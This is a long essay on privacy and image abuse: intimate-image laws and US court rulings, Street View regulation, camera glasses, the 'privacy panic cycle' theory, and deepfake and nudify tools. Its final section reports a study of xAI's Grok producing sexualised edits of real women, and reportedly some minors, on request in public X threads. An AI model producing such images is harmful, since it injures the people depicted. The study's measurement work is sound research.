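On 31 August 2014, someone posted hundreds of private pictures of celebrities, mostly women, on the message board 4chan. Hackers had obtained many of them by sending emails that imitated Apple or Google security messages and asked for passwords. The actress Jennifer Lawrence, one of the victims, told *Vanity Fair*, "It is not a scandal. It is a sex crime." Reddit, a discussion site where huge numbers of people had looked at the pictures, banned the forum devoted to them after about a week. In early 2015, it banned all intimate images posted without consent. Twitter did the same in March, and in June Google agreed to remove such pictures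 from search results for a person's name.

The movement for new laws had already begun before the leak. That April, Citron had counted seven states with laws and 18 with bills, in an article quoted on the website of Bennett & Bennett, a law firm that opposed such laws. The leak probably had more effect on the technology companies, which could make a picture harder to find but had until then mostly left victims to deal with the problem themselves.

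Supporters of these laws disagreed about whether they should require malice. Citron's article defended statutes that punished only people who acted "knowingly and maliciously", which would be easier to reconcile with free speech. Franks objected that many offenders want money, attention or a laugh, and that their victims are no better off for it. In a 2017 American survey for the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a victims' group of which Franks was then an officer, 79 percent of those who admitted sharing someone's picture without consent said they had meant no harm, which supports her objection. Offenders have an obvious reason to say this, but under the statutes Citron's article defended, a prosecutor would still have to prove malice.

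### Three free speech challenges

The First Amendment protects most true speech, and a leaked photograph counts as true speech. Bennett & Bennett's *Are Statutes Criminalizing Revenge Porn Constitutional* disputed Citron's argument that speech about purely private matters gets weaker protection, arguing that the Supreme Court had drawn that distinction only in civil cases and never to uphold a criminal ban on speech. The objection had some force, because the Court had refused in 2010 to create a new category of unprotected speech for videos of animal cruelty and seemed unlikely to create one for nude photographs.

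State courts mostly avoided the problem by treating the pictures as protected speech and upholding the laws anyway. In *State v. VanBuren*, a woman had sent nude pictures of herself to a man on Facebook. VanBuren, who was involved with him, got into his account, posted the pictures publicly and tagged the sender. In 2018 the Vermont Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding test, which requires a state to show that a law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. The judges thought that nude pictures contribute almost nothing to public debate, and compared the law to bans on disclosing medical records. They also noted that the law was limited, requiring an intent to harm and exempting matters of public concern.

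The court still dismissed the case against VanBuren in 2019 because prosecutors had no evidence that the woman could reasonably have expected privacy. She was not in a relationship with the man when she sent him the pictures, and he had not promised to keep them to himself. By this reasoning, a woman who sends a picture to a new acquaintance may have no protection, even though VanBuren, who broke into the man's account, plainly knew that the pictures weren't meant for her.

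Illinois had a broader law, which didn't require intent to harm. Bethany Austin was using a tablet that shared her fiancé's account when she found nude pictures that a neighbour had sent him. The engagement ended, and he told his family that she was crazy. She wrote to his cousin to give her version and enclosed four of the pictures. In *People v. Austin* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld the law by five votes to two. The court used an easier test than Vermont's because, it said, the law regulates how someone obtained a picture and whether its subject agreed to its disclosure, not what the picture expresses. The dissenters answered that the law did depend on content, since nobody could apply it without looking at the picture to see whether it was sexual. They seem to have been right about that. They also thought it wrong to threaten Austin with prison for defending her reputation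 in a private letter.

In *State v. Casillas* (2020), a Minnesota man used his ex-girlfriend's passwords to find a sexual video of her with someone else, threatened to release it, and then sent it out. The Minnesota Supreme Court found that the state's law passed even strict scrutiny, even though, like the Illinois law, it required no intent to harm. The court relied on the severe harm to victims and on the law's exemptions for news, medicine and commercial material. It therefore didn't decide whether the Illinois dissenters were right about the test.

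So the critics were largely right that judges would not invent a new exception to free speech, but courts upheld the laws anyway, which the critics had not expected. In 2021 the highest criminal court in Texas also upheld such a law, reversing a lower court that had struck it down. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Austin's appeal and has not decided whether these laws are constitutional. The courts that upheld them were dealing with real pictures, and they relied heavily on the idea that the victim had lost control of private information.

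### What the laws now cover

Every American state now punishes people who distribute authentic intimate images without consent. South Carolina was the last to pass such a law, in May 2025, and Massachusetts was the second-last, in June 2024. The Massachusetts legislature had outlawed upskirting in two days, but it took ten more years to protect people who had posed for their pictures. The difficulty of drafting a law can't explain the delay, because by then dozens of other states had laws Massachusetts could have copied.

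Since October 2022, federal law has let victims sue over intimate images shared without their consent. A victim can claim either her actual losses or a fixed $150,000, plus her lawyer's fees. The fixed sum helps because it is hard to put a dollar value on humiliation. She can also ask to sue under a pseudonym, which reduces the publicity that had kept women out of court. The right is still of little use against a defendant with no money. Since 2025, the TAKE IT DOWN Act has also made it a federal crime to publish such images online, including AI-made ones.

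Elsewhere, lawmakers have tended to drop the requirement of malice and to punish more people. England and Wales made it an offence in 2015 to disclose a sexual picture with intent to cause distress, and since January 2024 prosecutors have not had to prove that intent for the basic offence. In 2014 Japan passed a law against distributing private sexual images, and its 2023 law on secret filming allows up to three years in prison. Since 2020 South Korea has also punished people who merely possess or watch illegally filmed material.

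### Sexting

Meanwhile, more people began willingly sending each other intimate pictures. The Pew Research Center found in 2012 that 6 percent of American adults with mobile phones had sent a sexually suggestive nude or nearly nude picture or video of themselves, and two years later the figure was 9 percent. Rates are much higher among young adults. Mori and colleagues (2020) combined 50 studies of people aged 18 to 29 and estimated that 38 percent had sent a sext and 42 percent had received one.

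Teenagers sext less. In a 2018 analysis of about 110,000 people under 18, Madigan and colleagues estimated that 15 percent had sent a sext. In 2022, some of the same researchers estimated 19 percent from newer studies but concluded that the rate had probably levelled off. Many of the studies count explicit text messages as sexts, so the share who have sent a picture is lower.

These figures partly support the claim that intimate pictures became ordinary. Sending them is common among young adults, but most have not done it. The law has not fully accepted it either, since in many American states a 17-year-old who sends a nude selfie can still face prosecution for child pornography.

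The 2018 analysis and its 2022 update give no sign that unauthorised sharing became rarer, although dozens of states criminalised it in the meantime. The first estimated that 12 percent of teenagers had forwarded a sext without consent, and the second put the figure at 14.5 percent, though the difference may only reflect which studies each included. In Japan, CP24 reports, recorded voyeurism cases involving minors rose almost sixfold in 2024 and increased again in 2025. Like internet piracy, forwarding a friend's picture seems to have become illegal faster than it became socially unacceptable. Sexting also creates more opportunities for unauthorised sharing, because any picture sent in confidence can be leaked.

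### Who gets the blame

Public figures' experiences suggest blame moved at least partly from the victim to the leaker. In 1984 Vanessa Williams gave up her title as Miss America after *Penthouse* announced it would publish nude photographs of her without her permission. In 2007 the actress Vanessa Hudgens apologised when a nude picture of her leaked, and Disney, her employer, said it hoped she had "learned a valuable lesson". When nude photographs of Jennifer Lawrence leaked in 2014, she started to write an apology but decided she had nothing to be sorry for. The following year the head of the Miss America organisation apologised to Williams on stage.

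Not everyone had changed their mind. A few weeks after the 2014 leak, Günther Oettinger, who was about to become the European commissioner for digital affairs, told the European Parliament that celebrities who were stupid enough to put nude pictures of themselves online couldn't expect protection. An unknown teenager whose classmates have her picture also lacks the fame, lawyers and sympathetic interviewers that these women had.

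A survey of 4,274 Australians by Henry, Powell and Flynn (2017) is more representative of ordinary opinion. About 80 percent thought it should be a crime to share a nude or sexual picture without permission. But 70 percent agreed that people should know better than to take nude selfies, even if they never send them to anyone, and 62 percent thought that someone who sends a picture is at least partly responsible if it ends up online. So at least half of the respondents wanted to criminalize sharing such pictures without permission and also faulted people for taking them. No comparable survey exists from the 1980s, so it is impossible to say how much worse the blame used to be.

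## Street View and camera glasses, 2007–2026

Most legislatures eventually prohibited hidden filming and the leaking of intimate pictures. Street View, Google's collection of street-level photographs, also showed people and their homes without asking them, and it provoked lawsuits and official bans, but most people now use it without concern. Camera glasses seemed to have failed by 2015, but Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, now sells millions of them and faces many of the same complaints. Both products mostly record ordinary scenes, as the hand camera did, so they are a good modern test of whether people simply get used to being photographed.

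### A cat in a window

Google launched Street View in May 2007 with pictures of five American cities. Cars with roof cameras had photographed the streets, and software joined the photographs into panoramas that anyone could rotate and zoom. People complained within days. Mary Kalin-Casey of Oakland, California, looked up her building and saw her cat through the living-room window. Other people searched for embarrassing scenes, such as a man outside a strip club, and shared them.

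Google answered, as defenders of street cameras do, that its cars photographed only what anyone could see from a public street. But Street View let people who had never been to Oakland study Kalin-Casey's window, which passers-by would only have glanced at.

At first Google removed a picture only if somebody complained, which didn't help people who didn't know they were in one. In 2008 it began to blur faces and number plates automatically. Google set a detector to mark anything that might be a face, so that it would miss few real ones, though this caused many false alarms. A second program then threw out the least plausible candidates, using what Google knew about how it took the pictures. Google's engineers reported in 2009 that the system blurred about 89 percent of faces and at least 94 percent of number plates.

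Blurring missed about one face in nine, and friends could still recognise someone with a blurred face by their coat or front door. But it protected most people from strangers, and it barely made Street View less useful, because users wanted to see the street and not the people in it.

### What courts and regulators required

Aaron and Christine Boring of Pittsburgh sued Google in 2008 after a Street View car drove up their private road and photographed their house and swimming pool. They relied partly on two of Prosser's privacy torts, intrusion and public disclosure of private facts. In *Boring v. Google* (2010), a federal appeals court rejected both claims, reasoning that no person of ordinary sensibilities would feel humiliated by a car entering an ungated drive and photographing the view. It did let the couple pursue a trespass claim. Like the German judges in the Bismarck case, the court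 based protection on the entry onto the land rather than on the photography. That December Google accepted a judgment that it had trespassed and paid the couple one dollar.

American privacy law therefore put little pressure on Google to change Street View. Foreign regulators applied much more, especially after a scandal over Wi-Fi data. In May 2010, after Hamburg's data protection commissioner had asked to inspect what the cars were collecting, Google admitted that they had been recording fragments of what people sent over unsecured Wi-Fi networks. It later conceded that the data included some complete emails and passwords. In 2013 it paid $7 million to settle with 38 American states and the District of Columbia. The episode badly damaged Google's main defence, which was that Street View recorded only what any passer-by could see.

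Austria's data protection authority stopped the cars in May 2010 because of the Wi-Fi collection. It lifted the ban within a year, subject to conditions, but Google didn't send the cars back until 2017.

In Japan, people complained that Street View's cameras were high enough to see over garden fences. Google agreed in 2009 to lower them by 40 centimetres and photograph 12 cities again. The lower cameras captured roughly what a pedestrian would see, which was what Google had always said Street View showed.

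Switzerland's commissioner took Google to court and at first won an order to make every face and number plate unrecognisable, by hand if necessary. In 2012 the Federal Supreme Court relaxed the order, accepting that automatic blurring would miss about 1 percent of cases, provided that Google corrected mistakes quickly and free of charge. Near places such as women's refuges, prisons, schools and hospitals, Google had to remove every identifying feature, including clothing and skin colour. The judges evidently thought a missed face mattered much more in these places, where the location itself reveals something about the person. Google also needed consent to publish pictures of enclosed gardens and courtyards that a person on foot couldn't see into.

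### Germany's blurred houses

Germans objected to pictures of their homes as well as of themselves. Google's German headquarters are in Hamburg, so the city's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) supervised the launch of Street View. HmbBfDI's annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2023* (2024), describes the conditions the office set in 2010. Google had to obscure all faces and number plates, as well as private property if the people affected objected, which they could do before the pictures appeared.

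Google's *How many German households have opted-out of Street View?* (2010) reported that 244,237 of 8,458,084 households, or 2.89 percent, had opted out in the 20 cities in the first launch. One commenter on the post asked what all the fuss was about, while another thought the figure "actually seems kind of high".

Both reactions are reasonable. About 97 percent of households did not object, and since objecting was free and would probably work, that is fairly good evidence of acceptance. But some of them had presumably missed the announcement or not got round to objecting. The objections also hid more homes than those of the people who objected, because Google blurred a whole apartment building if one tenant asked. And nearly a quarter of a million households went to the trouble of objecting to a service that most of them had never seen in use.

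When residents objected and had their houses blurred, the blurring made those houses stand out, a problem that nobody seems to have planned for. After the launch in November 2010, vandals in Essen threw eggs at blurred houses and left notes saying that Google was cool. A campaigner named Jens Best had already recruited volunteers to photograph the blurred buildings from the street and post the pictures online. Best and his supporters believed that a public street belongs to everyone. They had a point, since Google's rules didn't bind anyone else with a camera, but the vandals punished people for using a right that the regulator had secured for them.

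In April 2011 Google said it would not add to or update its German pictures, even though a Berlin court had recently found the service lawful. For the next 12 years, Germans looking at Street View saw their cities as they had been between 2008 and 2010. Users couldn't find the Elbphilharmonie, Hamburg's best-known concert hall, according to a press release (HmbBfDI, 2024). The commissioner's report attributes the gap in updates to the strength of the opposition.

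On 25 July 2023, Google replaced all the old panoramas with pictures taken in 2022 and 2023. The 2010 rules still applied, and the commissioner made Google publicise the right to object before it published any of the new pictures. Because the old pictures were gone, anyone who wanted a house blurred had to ask again.

Google often handled these requests badly. When people objected by post or email, it frequently replied that it couldn't match the address to a building and told them to start again with its online form. The commissioner told Google to look up the address in public sources, such as the states' mapping portals, and complaints about this nearly stopped. Google also had to start telling people whether their objection had succeeded, and to stop asking whether they owned or rented their home, since it hardly ever checked the answer. In other cases, it had failed to blur a house or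 hadn't blurred it enough. The right to object would have protected people much less without an office to take up these complaints.

The relaunch attracted public interest but, in the commissioner's view, no critical debate comparable to that of 2010. The report suggests that Germans' attitudes to digital technology may have changed, but adds that they still lodged far more objections than people in other countries did. It gives no total to compare with the 244,237. Google's own survey found 91 percent approval, but Google had an obvious interest in publishing a high number, and people can approve of Street View and still want their own house left out.

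### Google Glass

In 2013, Google began selling Glass, a spectacle frame with a small screen above one eye and a camera beside it. The first buyers were selected "Explorers", who paid $1,500. A Seattle bar announced a ban before any of its customers could have owned a pair. Casinos and cinemas also banned Glass, and people called its wearers "Glassholes".

*Glass Half Empty* (2016), an essay by the law professor Jane Bambauer, collects reactions to Glass from the time. A *Wired* journalist wrote, "People get angry at Glass. They get angry at you for wearing Glass." Several Explorers faced aggression in San Francisco's Mission District, where residents associated the device with the wealthy newcomers who were driving up rents. Members of Congress wrote to Google to ask how people who didn't use Glass could avoid having their data collected.

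Glass could record video only on the wearer's command, so it was a fairly limited camera, and anyone who wanted to film strangers secretly could have bought a better one for less. People objected because they couldn't tell whether the wearer was filming, reading a message or doing nothing. The essay quotes a *New Yorker* writer who pointed out that when someone raises a camera or a phone, by contrast, "everyone knows what it means".

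Google tried to ease concerns about Glass. In 2013 it refused to allow face recognition apps, and the next year it published advice that included telling wearers not to be "creepy or rude". It stopped selling Glass to the public in January 2015 but kept it for workplaces. Google never published sales figures, but the price and restricted release must have kept sales low.

Glass was expensive, looked odd and had few obvious uses, and privacy complaints probably ended any chance it still had of succeeding. ITIF, a Washington think tank that promotes policies to speed up innovation, cites a finding that 7 out of 10 consumers would not use Glass because of privacy concerns. But many people who would never have paid $1,500 for it could still give privacy as their reason.

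### Meta's glasses and the recording light

Meta avoided most of these problems. In 2021 it began selling ordinary-looking Ray-Ban frames with a built-in camera, and it says its newest range starts at $299. A letter published by the ACLU of Massachusetts (2026), a civil liberties group, cites reports that Meta and its partner EssilorLuxottica sold more than seven million pairs in 2025. People could tell that someone wearing Glass might be filming, but the design that attracted buyers to Meta's glasses also made them harder for other people to notice.

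The main warning is now a small white light on the front of the frame. According to Meta (2026), it blinks once for a photograph and keeps blinking during a video, and the wearer can't switch it off. European regulators doubted from the start that people would notice the light or know what it meant, and Meta made it larger in the second generation. The glasses also make a shutter sound, but only the wearer can hear it. Meta considers it impractical to make the sound audible at a distance, although Japanese and Korean phones have had an audible shutter sound for two decades.

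People who wanted to film secretly began by covering the glasses' recording light with tape. From the second generation onwards, the camera would not work if the light was covered. Some people then disabled the light physically, and others sold this as a service. In July 2026 Meta announced an update that shuts off the camera if the glasses detect that the light has been tampered with or destroyed. A wearer could still start filming and then cover the light, but CBS News' *Meta says AI glasses fix stops users from secretly recording others* reported on 2 September that Meta had fixed this too. Meta told CBS that companies offering to disable the light had shut down as a result.

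Each of these changes addressed a complaint, and unlike a mandatory shutter sound, they don't bother people who use the glasses honestly. But the light only signals that the glasses are filming. To avoid being filmed, people still have to notice it, know what it means and be able to get away, and a woman stopped by a stranger on a beach may not be able to do any of these.

Much of the anger in 2026 was about men who filmed themselves approaching women and posted the videos. A California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysis cites a *Wired* article on accounts with millions of followers that specialise in such videos. In early findings, University of Sydney researchers (2026) classified about 60 percent of the interactions in one set of covertly filmed videos as potential harassment. Many of the women looked uneasy or tried to leave. In about 43 percent of the videos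 the researchers analysed, viewers posted abusive comments about the woman, and some revealed personal details about her. The women were often wronged by both the filming and the circulation of the videos. These figures cover only videos that men chose to publish, so they don't show how most owners of camera glasses behave.

In CBS News' *Woman covertly filmed by Meta AI smart glasses*, a woman who found that a man had secretly filmed her said, "I had no say." By late September, police and prosecutors in France, Spain, South Korea, Japan and the United States had opened cases against men accused of filming women and girls with the glasses, according to YAC News' *Meta glasses used to film women and girls without consent* (2026). The glasses had also become known as "pervert glasses," a label echoed in The News International's *Meta rolls out privacy fix for 'pervert smart glasses' after backlash*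 (2026). "Pervert" is a harsher insult than "glasshole," which mocked the wearer's arrogance, because it implies something close to a sexual offence. Bell (2026), in *The Meta Glasses backlash is changing how (or if) people use them*, describes owners adjusting their habits in response, so etiquette may be restraining some of them before the law does.

Legislators have concentrated on the recording light on smart glasses. Gizmodo reported in June 2026 that Pennsylvania had no law requiring the light or banning people from disabling it. A bill there would require one. According to LexisNexis, a California bill would go further. It would ban disabling the light and make it a crime to use a wearable device to record someone without explicit consent in a place of business where that person could reasonably expect privacy. Neither bill would help a woman filmed on a public pavement with the light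 on. As with upskirting, outlawing a device's worst uses is much easier than defining which ordinary filming is wrong.

### Putting names to faces

Face recognition would let people wearing camera glasses identify strangers by looking at them. In 2024 two Harvard students connected a pair of Meta's glasses to a commercial face recognition service and identified strangers on the Boston subway. They had to build the system themselves, but in February 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Meta was planning a similar feature, known internally as Name Tag, which it might release that year.

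The privacy group EPIC (2026) asked federal and state authorities to block it the same day. In April, 75 organisations, including groups that work with victims of domestic violence, signed the letter published by the ACLU of Massachusetts. They argued that stalkers would be among the most eager users and that no design change or opt-out could fix the problem, because nobody can get consent from everyone a wearer walks past. They were also angered by an internal document showing that Meta had considered launching during a "dynamic political environment" in which its likely critics would be busy with other things. Senator Markey's office also raised this in a letter.

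Meta said it was still only exploring the idea. In June, *Wired* found working parts of the system in the app that controls the glasses. *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026) reports that the feature was not switched on, but that Meta had begun adding the code in January. The code was designed to convert faces into biometric signatures, numerical descriptions that a computer can compare, and to store the faces it didn't recognise. Meta removed the code a day after *Wired*'s article and denied that the two were connected (Constantin, 2026, *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*). It did not promise to abandon the technology, and in July *Fortune* reported that Meta was testing a prototype likely to raise even more privacy concerns (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

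Meta had already backed down over face recognition in 2021, when it stopped automatically recognising people in Facebook users' photographs, citing growing concern in society. If fear of face recognition were simply fading, the plan for the glasses should have met less resistance than the Facebook feature did. The comparison isn't exact, because people uploaded their pictures to Facebook, whereas the glasses can record anyone who walks past.

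### The privacy panic cycle

Daniel Castro and Alan McQuinn of ITIF think such alarms follow a predictable course. ITIF's *New Report Illustrates How Overheated Rhetoric Creates a ‘Privacy Panic Cycle’* (2015) divides it into four stages. During "Trusting Beginnings", few people have the technology and hardly anyone worries about it. This stage ends at the "Point of Panic", when privacy advocates raise the alarm. During "Rising Panic", journalists and politicians spread the alarm until it peaks at the "Height of Hysteria". "Deflating Fears" begins as the public comes to understand the technology and its benefits, and continues to the "Point of Practicality". By "Moving On", the vast majority of consumers no longer believe the warnings. Castro and McQuinn's historical examples are the portable camera, the transistor and the radio tags that shops use to track goods.

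People can accept the theory and still believe that privacy matters and that things sometimes go wrong. Its best argument is that people judge a new technology when they have heard about its dangers but haven't yet experienced its benefits. The warnings cover everything the technology makes possible, although most people will never do most of it. Castro and McQuinn write that "social norms dissuade many practices that are feasible but undesirable". For example, Kodak owners could photograph a dinner party through the window, but few wanted to. People also forget failed predictions, so the next one gets just as much attention.

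Castro and McQuinn conclude that legislators should wait for actual harm before acting. They argue that acting too early delays products such as smart electricity meters. In ITIF's *When Should We Hit the Panic Button on Privacy Concerns?* (2015), Castro agrees that privacy advocates do important work in identifying harm to consumers, but wants them to focus on harms that have happened.

Bambauer adds that early critics might be sincere and still wrong, because engineers may find a way to keep a new device's benefits without the harms critics foresee. Critics assume the two will always come together because they did in older devices. Bambauer's *Glass Half Empty* is written as science fiction from 2030, when almost everyone wears a bracelet that films everything and deletes the footage after a week unless the wearer chooses to keep it. In this future, the public has largely forgotten why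 it hated Google Glass.

Street View in Germany fits the theory well, as does the casual snapshot. Street View caused enormous alarm there in 2010, but the worst predictions don't seem to have come true, and by 2023 there was little debate.

### Objections to the theory

Adam Thierer, a policy researcher who has written extensively about "technopanics", broadly agrees with Castro and McQuinn. But in Technology Liberation Front's *New ITIF Study on “Privacy Panics”* (2015), he complains that they never explain what kind of harm would be serious enough to justify alarm, and admits that his own work has the same weakness. This gap is serious because a theory about false alarms needs a way to recognise real ones. Slaw's *Privacy Panic Cycle*, a post on a Canadian legal site, suggests comparing the risks of a new technology with those of existing ones instead of assuming that the fear is baseless.

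The theory is also hard to disprove. When Pew Research Center surveys showed that Americans still worried about their privacy, ITIF (2016) counted this as further support and concluded that "consumer acceptance of new technology simply takes time". Because the theory sets no limit on that time, continuing fear can be read as the second stage of the cycle and fading fear as the third. Castro and McQuinn placed face recognition near the peak in 2015. Eleven years later, people unlock their phones with it every day while 75 organisations are trying to keep it out of glasses, and either fact could be taken as support for the theory.

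The main historical examples are all products that people now accept, so they can't show how often alarm turns out to be justified. Hidden cameras in changing rooms also caused alarm, and the public never came to accept them. The Wi-Fi scandal fully supports neither side, because Street View did go badly wrong, but not in the way predicted by people who feared it would photograph through their windows.

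In *Panic in Privacy City*, Henwood (2015), of New Zealand's privacy office, accepts that fear often rises and falls roughly as Castro and McQuinn describe, but argues that they ignore the effects of the alarm in the meantime. He writes that each scare helps make later products better at protecting privacy. Companies include the warnings in their risk assessments, the warnings influence laws and norms, and designers learn which mistakes to avoid. On this view, when a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the alarm may have been false or it may have prevented the disaster. As an example, Henwood cites researchers who hacked a Jeep in a demonstration, which he describes as a provocative response to years of ignored warnings.

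Henwood's argument can also be abused, because an advocate could claim credit for every disaster that didn't happen, just as ITIF can treat every one as proof of hysteria. Choosing between the two arguments requires checking what changed in each product and whether people calmed down afterwards.

### Did the fear fade, or did the product change?

It is misleading to cite Street View as something people simply got used to, because the service changed a great deal after the first complaints. The original version showed every face and number plate, and in Japan its cameras could see over garden fences. By 2012 Google had blurred most faces, lowered its Japanese cameras and accepted special rules in Germany and Switzerland. Nobody knows whether people would have come to accept the original version, because it lasted only about a year.

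Germany offers the best chance to separate the two explanations. The rules were essentially the same in 2010 and 2023, so new concessions can't explain why the second launch was so much quieter. Familiarity probably explains part of it. By 2023 Germans had spent years looking up holiday flats and restaurants in other countries' panoramas, and had seen that little harm came of it. But other circumstances had changed too. In 2010 people had just learned that Google's cars were recording their Wi-Fi traffic, and they didn't yet know whether the company would honour their objections. By 2023 they had a tested procedure and a regulator who enforced it. People who still minded could fill in a form instead of protesting publicly, and many did. The quieter launch therefore reflects both accommodation of those who objected and a good deal of acceptance among everyone else.

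The opposite has happened with camera glasses. Meta has improved the warning light several times in response to complaints, but complaints grew as more people bought the glasses. The police cases involve real women and girls, so even by Castro's standard legislators now have actual harm to act on. That holds even if, as a defender of the panic cycle could say, fear hasn't peaked yet. By contrast, Meta hasn't released face recognition, and most of the harm feared from it is still a prediction.

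The theory also doesn't easily explain why these complaints should fade. According to the theory, people relax as they discover a technology's benefits. That could happen with Street View, because the people whose houses it showed also used it to find other people's houses, but a woman whom a stranger films with his glasses gets no benefit from being filmed.

Blurring worked for Street View because neither Google nor its users needed to know who was in the pictures. It wouldn't satisfy a man who films women for his followers, because the women are the subject of his videos, or someone who makes a synthetic nude of a classmate, because they want her to be recognisable.

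## Face swaps, nudify apps and Grok, 2017–2026

The first AI-made sexual fakes required far more photographs of the victim than a darkroom composite, which a forger in the 1880s could make from one good portrait. In late 2017, a face swap required hundreds of pictures and days of processing, according to Vice's *This Horrifying App Undresses a Photo of Any Woman*, as well as an expensive graphics card and considerable technical knowledge. By the end of 2025, anyone with an X account could get a sexualised picture of a stranger by replying to her post.

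### Face swaps on Reddit

On 2 November 2017, a Reddit user called "deepfakes" opened a forum of the same name for putting female celebrities' faces into pornographic videos. The software needed images of a face from many angles and in many expressions, so actresses and singers were the easiest targets. Vice's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies* recounts that by mid-January 2018 members had built an application that made the software much easier to run, and that some of them then began sharing videos of high school girlfriends and other private citizens.

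Reddit closed the forum, which had more than 90,000 subscribers, on 7 February 2018. But the code was already public, and Ding and colleagues report that many members moved to MrDeepFakes, a new site for such videos.

Ajder, Patrini and colleagues (2019), in *The State of Deepfakes*, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, almost twice as many as seven months earlier, and 96 percent of them were pornographic. On the five pornographic sites whose subjects they analysed, every subject was a woman and 99 percent worked in entertainment. People who couldn't make a face swap could now buy one. One service needed 250 photographs and two days to make one, and the cheapest videos cost $2.99.

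### An app that worked from one photograph

DeepNude, an early nudify app that could only produce women's bodies, went on sale on 23 June 2019. Its anonymous creator, who called himself Alberto, had trained it on more than 10,000 nude photographs. The app turned a single clothed picture into a nude in about 30 seconds on an ordinary computer. The free version covered the result with a large watermark, while the $50 version left only a small stamp reading "FAKE". Vice found the nudes passably realistic when the original was a sharp, well-lit picture of a woman in a bikini, but often poor otherwise.

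Alberto told Vice that his app "doesn't change much", because anyone could do the same in Photoshop after a few hours of tutorials. He was partly right, since a skilled editor could fake a nude by hand in several minutes. But the app had 95,464 active users that June, though it was on sale for less than a week. Few of them can have been skilled editors, so the need for a few hours of practice had probably put most people off.

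Vice's article brought so many visitors that the website crashed, and the creators withdrew the app within days. "We don't want to make money this way," they wrote, according to the BBC's *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down*, and they promised refunds. Copies already downloaded kept working. Three weeks later the creators sold the software to an anonymous buyer for $30,000. Other people repackaged it, and two new websites offered what they called an improved version for $1 a photograph or $20 a month.

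### Bots and subscription sites

On 11 July 2019, less than three weeks after DeepNude's launch, someone launched a Telegram bot that probably ran a copy of the same software. According to *Automating Image Abuse* (Ajder, Patrini and Cavalli, 2020), the bot processed images on its own servers, so users needed only a phone. It was free, but users could pay about $1.50 for enough credit to remove watermarks and skip the queue.

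By the end of July 2020, two Telegram channels had published 104,852 of the bot's pictures. The report treats this as the number of women targeted, but some women may appear more than once, and nobody knows how many pictures users kept private.

In a poll of the bot's users, 70 percent said they were targeting private individuals and only 16 percent celebrities. Giorgio Patrini, who co-wrote the report, explained in BuzzFeed News' *Thousands Of Women Have No Idea* that "only one profile picture from Facebook is enough". The comparison with 2019 is rough, because the 2019 figures describe videos on public sites and the poll records what users said about themselves. But Patrini's explanation is convincing, because few private people had hundreds of usable photographs online in 2017, while almost everyone had one.

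*A Revealing Picture* (Lakatos, 2023) describes how custom work on niche forums became an automated business. In one month, 34 providers drew more than 24 million unique visitors. 404 Media's *New Research Shows Deepfake Harassment Tools Spread on Social Media* reports a separate count of 21 million monthly visits to 31 sites, which researchers could easily find through X, Google and Bing. Neither figure counts the pictures people made. The OECD's *Telegram AI Bots Misused for Creating Deepfake Nudes* (2024) collects press reports of Telegram bots with millions of users and of blackmailers using the bots' images, much as the gang of 1905 used "trick photographs".

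### Taylor Swift and the schools

In late January 2024, AI-generated sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X. X removed one post after it had more than 45 million views and temporarily blocked searches for her name. Journalists traced some of the images to a Telegram group whose members had typed descriptions into a commercial image generator. The members didn't have to supply a photograph, because image generators learn famous faces from their training images.

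Fakes of celebrities had been common for six years, so the main change was the audience. People had to go looking for MrDeepFakes, but X showed the pictures of Swift to users who weren't looking for them.

In schools the audience is tiny by comparison, but it includes nearly everyone the victim sees each day. Since 2023, nearly 90 schools in 28 countries have reported that students used nudify tools on classmates (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, *It Takes a Forum*, 2026). At least 600 victims are known, more than 60 of them in one North American case. These must be undercounts, since they include only cases that an adult discovered and reported. Ding and colleagues mention yearbook photographs and social media posts as typical source pictures, and a student can hardly avoid appearing in either.

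### Grok on X

Before Grok, anyone making and spreading a synthetic nude usually had to find a tool, get a picture of the victim and upload it, generate the fake in private, and then post it somewhere else. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, point out that Grok combined these four steps. X users can summon the chatbot, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, in any public conversation. A man who saw a woman's photograph on X could ask Grok to change it, and Grok posted the result in the same thread, where she and her followers could see it.

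Grok gained its image-editing feature in December 2025. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok then generated three million sexualised images, including some of minors, in less than two weeks, according to Dutch News' *EU parliament calls for ban on AI nudity-generating apps* (2026). That is nearly 30 times as many as the Telegram channels had published by July 2020, though "sexualised" is probably a broader category than the bot's nudes.

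On 9 January 2026, X limited image requests to Grok's public account to paying subscribers. Five days later it announced technical restrictions to stop users from editing real people into revealing clothing. The European Commission opened an investigation the same month.

Fontana and colleagues collected their data after both changes, between 19 February and 27 March. They used ten accounts to load Grok's most recent public replies at random times, which gave them 2,039,067 conversations. Grok had produced an image in 51,477 of these, and the pictures were still available in 50,041. An open-source AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have requested an intimate image of a real person and received one. A researcher checked each by hand and confirmed 1,526. In 57 of them, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Grok therefore produced intimate images of real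 people in 3.05 percent of the conversations whose pictures were still available, or 2.94 percent excluding those 57.

Many users asked for revealing or sexualised clothing rather than asking outright for a nude. About 60 percent of the confirmed conversations included a request for more revealing clothes, 54 percent for a sexualised outfit such as a bunny suit, and 42 percent for removing clothing or showing more skin. Most conversations combined several kinds of change. A filter that detects only nudity or explicit words would therefore miss much of the abuse, since an instruction to shorten a skirt may be innocent in another context.

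A few people made a large share of the requests. The confirmed cases involved 839 users, but 170 repeat requesters accounted for 56 percent of the cases. Nine users accounted for a fifth, so X could have prevented about 300 cases in this sample by suspending those accounts in time.

The study shows that the January restrictions didn't stop the abuse, but it can't show whether they reduced it because it has no comparable data from before they took effect. It also leaves out private use of Grok and pictures deleted before the researchers could analyse them. Deciding whether an image was intimate was partly a matter of judgement, and the researchers sometimes disagreed.

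### Compared with a darkroom composite

| Method | What the maker needed | Photographs of the victim | Time | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkroom composite, 19th century | Darkroom, training | One suitable portrait | Probably hours | Materials and skilled labour |
| Face swap, late 2017 | Technical knowledge, graphics card | Hundreds | Days | Free software, costly hardware |
| Bought face swap, 2019 | Someone to pay | 250 at one service | Two days at that service | From $2.99 |
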